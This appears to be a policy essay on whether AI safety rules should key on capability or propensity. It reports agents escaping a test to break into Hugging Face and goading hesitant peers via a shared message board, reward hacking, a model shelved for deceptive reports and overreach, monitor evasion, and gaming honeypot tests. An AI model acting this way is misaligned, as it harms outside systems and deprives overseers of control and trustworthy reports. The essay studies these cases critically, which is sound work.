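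Even a somewhat higher estimate would have triggered few requirements. Sol already had a High rating in cybersecurity, which requires safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal deployment. Only a few staff used the research model, and a test isn't a large-scale deployment anyway. Only a Critical rating would have imposed requirements during development.

It is debatable whether the break-in met the Critical definition. A model can meet it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI writes that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which sounds very similar. Yet it later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical. OpenAI could argue that the framework rates a single model, whereas hundreds of agents carried out the attack together.

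That reply exposes a weakness in the capability tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that would ruin their own chances of passing but produce useful information for the others. A test that keeps agents apart can't measure what they can do together, however well the testers draw out each agent's abilities. The agents had built the message board themselves, and it raised what they could do well above what OpenAI had set out to measure.

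Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, made a related criticism soon after the disclosure. According to *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), he said OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. He thought a developer should reassess a long-running task, and whether to continue it, whenever the agent gains new abilities or tools.

### Duties that begin after the test

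The main failure was timing. Under capability thresholds, developers test a model before it is rated, and so before anyone knows which safeguards it needs. They also run the test with some of the model's usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and the agents with larger budgets were more likely to find and use the message board.

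The test therefore combined high ability, weak restraints, long running times and problems with no honest solution. This is not a reason to stop testing capabilities, but a rule that ties duties to deployment rests on the assumption that testing is harmless. That is no longer safe to assume for agents that can attack the computers running the test.

The framework covers only severe harm, and the break-in fell far short of what OpenAI counts as severe. A defender could therefore say that the framework didn't fail. That is a correct reading of the document, but it is less convincing as a defence, because the same gap would have existed if the agents had been able to do much more damage. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

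### A propensity that nobody had to measure

The earliest warnings were about what the agents tended to do. After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and found that elaborate cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward.

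Version 2 of the framework did not require OpenAI to look for such trends or to act when one appeared. If it had, the company might have noticed the problem weeks before the break-in. But it might also have missed the problem, because the communication was rare in training and OpenAI found the trends with monitors it had improved after learning what to look for.

An ordinary propensity test could easily have missed the danger too, because the agents influenced each other. Only a small share of all the agents attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, at least briefly. Testing agents one at a time would have shown a rate close to the low overall one, since the far higher rate appears only when an agent can read messages from hundreds of others that are already cheating.

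OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents recognised the attack as unethical and left. A useful propensity test would have to measure how often agents give in to such pressure, as well as how often they misbehave alone.

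A requirement on propensity would have been useful mainly as an early warning. Monitoring during the test would still have been necessary, because nobody had thought to test for this behaviour. OpenAI has since built the honeypot test described earlier from the hardest ExploitGym problems, which shows that it can measure at least part of the tendency now that the behaviour is known.

### Would the production safeguards have worked?

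OpenAI's claim that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in rests on trials of several of them, on the test itself or on records of the attack:

- Its classifiers for dangerous cyber activity would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe.
- With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.
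- The auto-review check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tried.

Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions, though they did not investigate the claim. But hacking was the assigned task, so the classifiers would have flagged the test as well, and would have prevented the incident largely by stopping OpenAI from making the measurement it wanted.

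The reduction in propensity is impressive, but it may not be enough with this many agents. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 700 attacked Hugging Face. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers. Seven agents would have achieved much less than 700, but a single agent found the exposed login details and shared them with the rest.

Monitoring is more promising because it doesn't have to lower the test score. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate probably overstates how well the system would have worked. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert on 27 June did not stop the test.

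### Incidents elsewhere

Other developers' models have behaved similarly. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, as The Free Press Journal reported. Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise took unauthorised actions too. Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. These cases make it unlikely that the problem was peculiar to one OpenAI model, but they don't show how often such incidents happen, because developers investigate and disclose them unevenly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

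### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model of "Sol capability or higher" uses tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

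The agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling much larger parts of its systems. A response within an hour would therefore have been useful here, although it would be far too slow to save a shop's database.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it unless the company monitors everything. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, monitoring would add about 10% to its total inference compute. That is still a large amount, and it helps explain why OpenAI hadn't monitored everything before.

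When OpenAI promised to revise its framework, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI did not present the changes as a response to the break-in alone. Evidence that Astra might be Critical had arrived at about the same time.

Capability again triggers the new monitoring duty. This is a sensible way to decide where to spend money first, and the threshold is low enough that it would presumably have covered the research model. But OpenAI still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol, and its leaders say they got that kind of judgement wrong. The rule also doesn't cover a weaker model that cheats just as readily. Once the duty applies, however, the monitors look at what the model does, so OpenAI decides when to intervene based on the model's behaviour.

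OpenAI's technical report contains two plans that would rely less on capability. The company intends to set propensity thresholds for misaligned behaviour during training, with responses ranging from a correction before the next run to immediate containment, although the report gives no figures for them. OpenAI also aims to extend monitoring to every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Access to tools would then trigger monitoring, so a weak model with a tendency to misbehave would no longer be exempt.

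## Have training or release decisions rested on propensity evidence?

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, but only after releasing it. OpenAI announced its plan for propensity thresholds in August 2026. The next month it shelved a model before release, which is the clearest public case so far of a developer acting on propensity evidence.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

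GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to follow GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped the release. Most of the public details come from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. As quoted by thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the Journal reported that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects:

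- **Honesty.** It showed more deception, and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done.
- **Scope.** It pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

These findings come from a named executive. The planned October launch date rests on the Journal's reporting.

The press accounts don't name the tests. OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra for deception in coding work, honesty when a search tool is broken, respect for warnings, and behaviour in simulated offices, so it could have run the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and compared the results. OpenAI normally publishes such results in a system card when it releases a model, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept the evidence against it private.

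Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work. Jain gave no figure for the bar, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI had set one before it saw the results.

A suitable pass mark would be hard to choose. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. An agent that is better at overcoming obstacles may also bypass those its user put there deliberately. If OpenAI limited only unauthorised actions, a model could meet the limit by giving up whenever a task became difficult.

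It is also unclear who made the decision. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a committee advises and the chief executive decides, but the press accounts don't link the shelving to that procedure. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was made in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

Altman's explanation somewhat weakens the case as evidence of restraint. A coding agent that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a risk, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A harmful tendency that customers liked, as they seemed to like GPT-4o's flattery, would be a harder test of restraint. Still, the model was better at complex tasks, and OpenAI gave up a planned release because of how it behaved, even though no published capability threshold limited that behaviour.

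### GPT-6.2, seven weeks later

OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the problems, and hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future versions of GPT-6. On 17 November it published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main findings on alignment:

| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
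|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its work | More deception about what it had done | More likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting |
| Behaviour as an agent | More inclined to exceed its authorised scope | Similar on most alignment tests, particularly in agentic work |
| OpenAI's decision | Not released | Released |

Both models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at some aspect of honest reporting. If OpenAI had required each new model to do at least as well as its predecessor on every alignment test, that rule would have blocked both.

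OpenAI could reply, and may well be right, that failing to mention an obstacle is a lesser fault than giving a false account of what the agent did, and that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't share the scope problem. But outsiders can't compare the two models' rates or check them against a limit set in advance. The main objection to an unpublished standard is that outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, or whether OpenAI relaxed it after skipping one release.

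Competition gives a company a reason to relax its standard. OpenAI has said that pausing its most capable models to work on safety put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply similar standards.

The scores may also be less reassuring than they look. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

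OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was checking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Such reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model look better than it is. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. This supports using such tests to compare models, as OpenAI did when it found that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse, but it doesn't show what score is good enough.

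### Pauses in training and internal use

Several of OpenAI's other decisions also relied partly on how models behaved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. The pause rested on propensity evidence, but that evidence came from real use rather than from planned tests.

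OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run in August, partly because it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It hoped to get this evidence from smaller training runs and tests, and was checking its safeguards at the same time. Because it had announced no figure for how much evidence would be enough, outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence or the safeguards had led it to restart the run.

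In another halt, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days because of a single incident. On 20 September, a research model in training had used a badly configured internet address system to get round its network restrictions. The model's action was evidence about its propensity, but it also exposed a gap in OpenAI's network that the company would have had to close however rarely its models looked for gaps. The halt did not include GPT-6.1 Astra.

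Some delays do not rest on propensity evidence. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks, but according to TechCrunch, it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI also uses propensity evidence more routinely, tracking how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at each stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI says these signals help it decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This would address one of the failures before the Hugging Face break-in, when cheating became more common during training and nobody acted on the trend.

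### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September would require propensity evidence to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants the documentation to develop into full safety cases, but calls these "an aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and by thezvi, a developer would first have to show that training doesn't reward the wrong behaviour. People and AI agents would review the training tasks, and the programs that grade the model would penalise cheating. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.

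The developer would then measure alignment, including with stress tests designed to find the worst behaviour. It would also track whether the model recognises tests, and set "blocking thresholds". A threshold that stops a run because of the model's behaviour is a propensity requirement. The Indian Express gives no figures for these thresholds.

Other parts of the safety case don't depend on the model behaving well. The developer would use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train), and would close the gaps it found. Monitors would watch the run live and could pause it automatically. The developer would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, so that investigators could trust those records.

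Before a training run, staff would imagine how it might go wrong and could record their dissent. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run. thezvi would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the decision isn't left to one level of management. That would help, since those three leaders may share the same reason to keep training.

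thezvi also wants any attempt or intention to misbehave to count as a misalignment incident, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This is a good suggestion. If an agent tries to break out of a sandbox and the sandbox holds, no harm is done, but the attempt says as much about the agent's propensity as a successful escape would. A developer that counted only successful escapes would mainly be measuring its sandbox.

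The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, so they wouldn't have determined whether OpenAI could release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's post of 18 November covers what happens later as well. OpenAI combines alignment, isolation, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, and relies on them differently at each stage:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A restricted sandbox without the live internet | Isolation and monitoring, with a safety case that includes evidence of aligned behaviour |
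| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment tests, blocking safeguards and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect to it | Protection against both misuse and misalignment at scale |

The evidence for moving a model to the next stage comes mainly from the more restricted stage before it. Tests before internal use can miss failures that appear once staff give a model real work, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model.

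The December post describes how OpenAI reaches its decisions but contains no pass mark. The company combines test results with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and attempts to provoke misbehaviour, in which "auditor" agents repeatedly change the task and surroundings to see what the model will do. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI's approach makes it harder for a model to pass by doing well on a few familiar tests, but it gives the company more room to decide what the evidence shows.

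### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, examined whether Claude Opus 4 might take misaligned actions on its own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but not completely negligible.

In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relied on more than the model's good behaviour. It was moderately confident both that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model couldn't carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic also considered particular ways the model could cause harm, such as planting weaknesses in the company's code, and the obstacles it would face. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion.

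Much of the propensity evidence comes from the alignment sections of Anthropic's system cards. These have included automated audits, in which one AI model tests another in many scenarios, along with tests for covert sabotage, reviews of internal use and studies of the model's internal activity. The rating combines this evidence with capabilities and safeguards, so it can stay the same even if a model's behaviour gets worse, provided its monitoring improves enough.

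Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, and released both. The second rating is higher, but neither gives a failure rate. A higher rating could mean that the new model behaves worse, that it is more capable, that the evidence is weaker, or that Anthropic judges the same evidence more strictly. Readers have to follow the argument behind the rating to find out which.

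No rating in Anthropic's risk reports is publicly known to have blocked a release. The closest case came before the first report, in 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it internally or externally because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version, in which it believed the problem was largely fixed. Anthropic might never have released the early version anyway, but the case shows that a propensity test can lead outsiders to make a clear recommendation.

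### Six reports without a rate

Companies can also publish individual cases of misbehaviour. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't disclosed the episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. OpenAI promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour and published its misalignment reporting framework on 16 September.

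In one disclosed case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A description like this shows how the failure happened and lets outsiders dispute OpenAI's interpretation. For example, they might see a misunderstood instruction where OpenAI sees misalignment. But it doesn't show how often agents disable alerts.

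OpenAI's six reports under the framework can't show this either. Six cases would be a rate of about one in 1,700 if the models had done 10,000 tasks, but about one in 1.7 million if they had done ten million. Even if the number of tasks were known, it would give only the rate of published cases, because monitors miss some misbehaviour, safeguards block some before it can develop, and OpenAI decides which of the remaining cases to write up. If the number of reports doubled, the models might be behaving worse, or OpenAI might have become better at finding cases or more open about them.

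Other counts of OpenAI's incidents differ enormously. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". thezvi mentions "tens of thousands of incidents" as background to the Florida attorney general's request for a court order against the company. The counts probably differ mostly because people are counting different things. To calculate a rate, a regulator would have to define an incident and require companies to report the number of tasks as well as the number of incidents.

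### What outside assessors can check

Outsiders have little information about GPT-6.1 Astra beyond an interview and some brief statements. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they can read the system card and test the released model, though they can't see everything OpenAI can.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements for closer outside assessment by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

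Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's intentions and whether the models have tried to do so in internal use. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

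Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but critics say the agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

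thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That omission matters most for release decisions. An assessor could confirm every test result for a model and still not know whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to the previous one.

Transluce's work with OpenAI comes closest to addressing this question. In a first, six-week assessment, Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organizations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. But in the first assessment, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would exclude a shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

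## How could a rule combine capability and propensity?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing how badly a model has to behave before the company takes that step. A rule would have to settle this in advance, and also say how the answer depends on what the model can do. Companies, lawmakers and researchers have used or proposed five designs:

- **Capability alone.** Once a model reaches a stated ability, the developer must add fixed safeguards. OpenAI treats help with biological weapons this way.
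- **Capability, then evidence.** Once a model reaches the ability, the developer must also produce evidence about how it behaves. Google DeepMind's latest framework does this for models that can get round basic oversight.
- **Joint tiers.** Duties begin only when a model has both the ability and the tendency. The EU Code allows such tiers but doesn't require them.
- **Limited access.** The developer or customer restricts the model's tools, permissions and uses, whatever its abilities or aims. This is the proposal in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.
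- **Rules for every model.** A law or company policy forbids certain behaviour, or requires reports of it, at every level of ability. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set a limit of this kind on dishonesty.

### Four invented models

Suppose four models work as coding agents, and the harm in question is unauthorised destructive action, such as deleting a customer's data or attacking a stranger's server. Misuse is a separate matter, because a strong model needs protection against malicious users however well it behaves. Each developer tests its model's propensity for such actions on 10,000 jobs.

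| Invented model | Above the cyber threshold? | Rate of destructive actions | Expected in a million jobs | Chance that the test shows at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, well behaved | Yes | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Strong, rare lapses | Yes | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Weak, well behaved | No | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Weak, frequent lapses | No | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | Almost 100% |

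The last column is based on the generous assumption that a model behaves the same way in the test as it does at work. Even so, both strong models will usually produce a clean record, although one is a hundred times as likely to do damage as the other. A rule that relies on this test must then treat them alike, so it either burdens the harmless model or lets the dangerous one through. The developer would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous model lapse at least once.

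As the next table shows, the second design requires a developer to prove that its highly capable model is safe, whereas a joint tier applies only if testing reveals a lapse.

| Design | Strong, well behaved | Strong, rare lapses | Weak, well behaved | Weak, frequent lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Burdened without need | Covered | Rightly left alone | **Escapes** |
| Capability, then evidence | Burdened without need, since 10,000 clean runs prove too little | Covered | Rightly left alone | **Escapes** |
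| Joint tiers | Pays for the test only | **Escapes** nine times in ten | Rightly left alone | **Escapes** |
| Limited access | Burdened without need | Harm limited, unless it breaks out | Burdened without need | Harm limited |
| Rules for every model | Pays for monitoring | Caught, but perhaps after the harm | Pays for monitoring | Caught quickly |

### Starting from capability

A rule based on capability alone needs only a capability test. METR's template for the EU Code, for example, sets the threshold at a model that can carry out state-level attacks on its own, for no more than human experts would cost. A developer can satisfy such a rule with safeguards aimed at outsiders, such as account bans, which don't reduce the risk from the model itself. It can also stay below the threshold by testing half-heartedly. The rule puts little burden on small developers, because they rarely train models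 near the threshold, but one that did would need the same list of safeguards as Google.

When capability triggers a duty to produce evidence, the developer also has to study the model's behaviour. OpenAI lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as its potential response once a model is High or Critical in any tracked area, and Anthropic's former affirmative case worked similarly. The main weakness is the choice of evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol looked far worse than GPT-6 Astra in one test of unauthorised attacks and far better in another, so a developer could write an honest report but fill it with the results that flatter its model. The work also takes a lot of staff time. Reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't scheme took about four person-months on its own, and few start-ups could spare the staff to write such an argument.

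Joint tiers, which combine capability and propensity, need the most measurement because the rule has to specify how often a model lapses as well as what it can do. None of the thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published combines the two. The easiest way for a developer to cheat is to run too few tests, because the model stays out of the tier if nobody sees it lapse. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would close this gap, but the developer would have to pay for more tests. At a dollar per run, 300,000 runs cost $300,000, whether the developer has ten employees or ten thousand. The EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets small companies write less detailed reports, but this doesn't reduce the cost of the tests.

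A better version of the joint tier would lower the permitted lapse rate as ability rises. The limit might be one lapse in 1,000 jobs for any agent that can run commands, and one in a million for an agent above the cyber threshold. The weak model with frequent lapses would then almost certainly fail, because it would lapse about 20 times in 10,000 runs and the limit allows ten. Testing it would also take relatively few runs, since 1,500 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lapse. Propensity tests therefore need the fewest runs for the models that capability thresholds miss, which is a good argument for not reserving them for the strongest models.

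### Limiting what a model can reach

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Apollo Research published in November 2025, sets both capability and propensity aside for the time being. A rule based on them would be ideal, it argues, but researchers don't yet agree on which ones a model would need to escape human control, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. Nor do separate thresholds show what several moderate abilities can do in combination. Policymakers can act sooner on three things outside the model:

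- **Deployment context.** This is the combination of a task and the place where the model does it. A model that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps to select targets, although both work for the military. Critical infrastructure, some military uses and AI research itself need the most caution, and direct control of nuclear weapons should be off limits whatever the benefits.
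- **Affordances.** For each tool, the developer or customer asks whether the task requires it, then works out everything the model could do with it, including the harmful things.
- **Permissions.** The model gets only the authorisations its task requires. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read the posts, for example, but not to publish any.

Whoever is responsible should repeat the exercise at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

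In the online shop, an agent that repairs web pages needs the page files. If it also has to look up orders, the owner can give it read-only access to the database, which protects the orders from changes whether the agent is reckless, confused or hostile. *The Loss of Control Playbook* similarly notes that a system with perfectly good aims could still malfunction.

Apollo did not have cases like the shop in mind. *The Loss of Control Playbook* sorts incidents by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. In one real case it considers, an agent deleted a database despite an instruction not to modify the code. In another, an agent bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option. The playbook classes both as "deviation", which falls short of loss of control, and concentrates on much larger disasters. The same limits would still have helped in both cases.

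The main measurement is an inventory of what the agent can reach, which a small company can make without a research team. For a strong model, the developer also has to know whether the limits on its access will hold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't supposed to have internet access, but they were good enough at hacking to get it. So a developer who limits a strong model's access still has to judge its capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* concedes that future systems may get round the limits in ways nobody can foresee.

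A developer can also comply on paper by describing the task broadly. If the agent's task is "run the shop", it needs nearly every permission. Customers may want the agent to have broad permissions, because an agent that can't delete anything can't tidy up either. Limiting permissions makes well-behaved models less useful, as much as it does bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, warns that deployers may face pressure to cut back on such limits when they are costly or slow to develop.

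### One standard of behaviour for every model

The last design bases the rule on what a model did rather than how capable it is. Companion chatbot laws already work partly like this, as do American duties to report certain incidents, though those duties apply only to models above a compute threshold. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control almost entirely by behaviour. As quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, its definition includes acting contrary to instructions, going beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown. A weak agent that deletes orders against instructions would fit this definition. But the bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are, not ban them.

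xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in August 2025 and set a number. Under xAI's framework, it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The test asks a model something neutrally, then asks again under pressure to lie, and compares the answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

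According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, about a week later. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Either reason might justify a different rule, but the published limit had no exception for weak models or for coding. In effect, after seeing the result, xAI replaced a rule for every model with one that combined capability and propensity.

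Its next results were worse but still within the limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the deception rate rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% and 46% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The limit was lenient enough to allow this increase, and it did not restrain sycophancy, which had no limit of its own and rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and 0.23 on xAI's measure.

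xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept the 1-in-2 limit in December. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), no longer gives a number for dishonesty, although the company says it still measures deception and sycophancy and trains its models against them.

A rule that applies to every model needs a clear definition of the forbidden act and a count of how often it happens, in tests or in use. A developer can lower that count by testing and monitoring less. Continuous monitoring could be a heavy burden for a small company, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor other people's copies. A duty to report only the incidents a developer learns about would be much less burdensome, but it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

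### Training to the test

Once a rule attaches consequences to a propensity test, developers will train their models to do well on it. The rule is partly meant to encourage this, but the training may remove the unwanted behaviour only in situations that resemble the test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4. In three honeypot tests, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The team then generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples of good conduct in them. For comparison, they also trained it on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

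| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the model doesn't take the bait | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that more often explain the model's ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

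Training Sonnet 4 on similar honeypots sharply cut its rate of misbehaviour, but didn't reduce misalignment in a separate set of automated audits. If a standard had allowed misbehaviour in up to 5% of honeypot runs, the model would have failed before the training and passed after it. A regulator who saw only the honeypot scores would have thought the model had become about seven times safer. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

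The problem also appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it partly on such honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from the training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which Anthropic hadn't trained that way.

The last row of the table is counterevidence. The advice conversations look very little like the honeypots, since the user has the dilemma and the model has no tools, but training on them lowered the honeypot rate just as far with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. The honeypot rate was 19% when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character.

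A model can pass a honeypot test with the same score whether its developer taught it to behave well in general or taught it to handle that kind of honeypot. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments, mostly on one older model, but it is the most direct evidence available on what a pass mark might encourage.

A model can also learn to recognise tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing a model's awareness of the test reliably increased misbehaviour. Anthropic found the same when it suppressed the internal activity linked to that awareness in a model that had almost never misbehaved in its tests. At least part of those good scores therefore came from noticing the test. But when OpenAI compared test results with real use, better scores still tended to go with better behaviour.

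Secret tests are the obvious precaution against developers training to the test. The EU Code already forbids signatories to train on outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, but it doesn't stop a company from writing thousands of similar scenarios, as Anthropic did. A standard could require two tests of the same tendency, one published and the other secret and quite different in form. If models usually score about the same on both, and a new model misbehaves in 3% of the published cases and 20% of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained to the test. The secret test would have to change regularly, because developers learn something from every score.

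### Is a weak requirement better than none?

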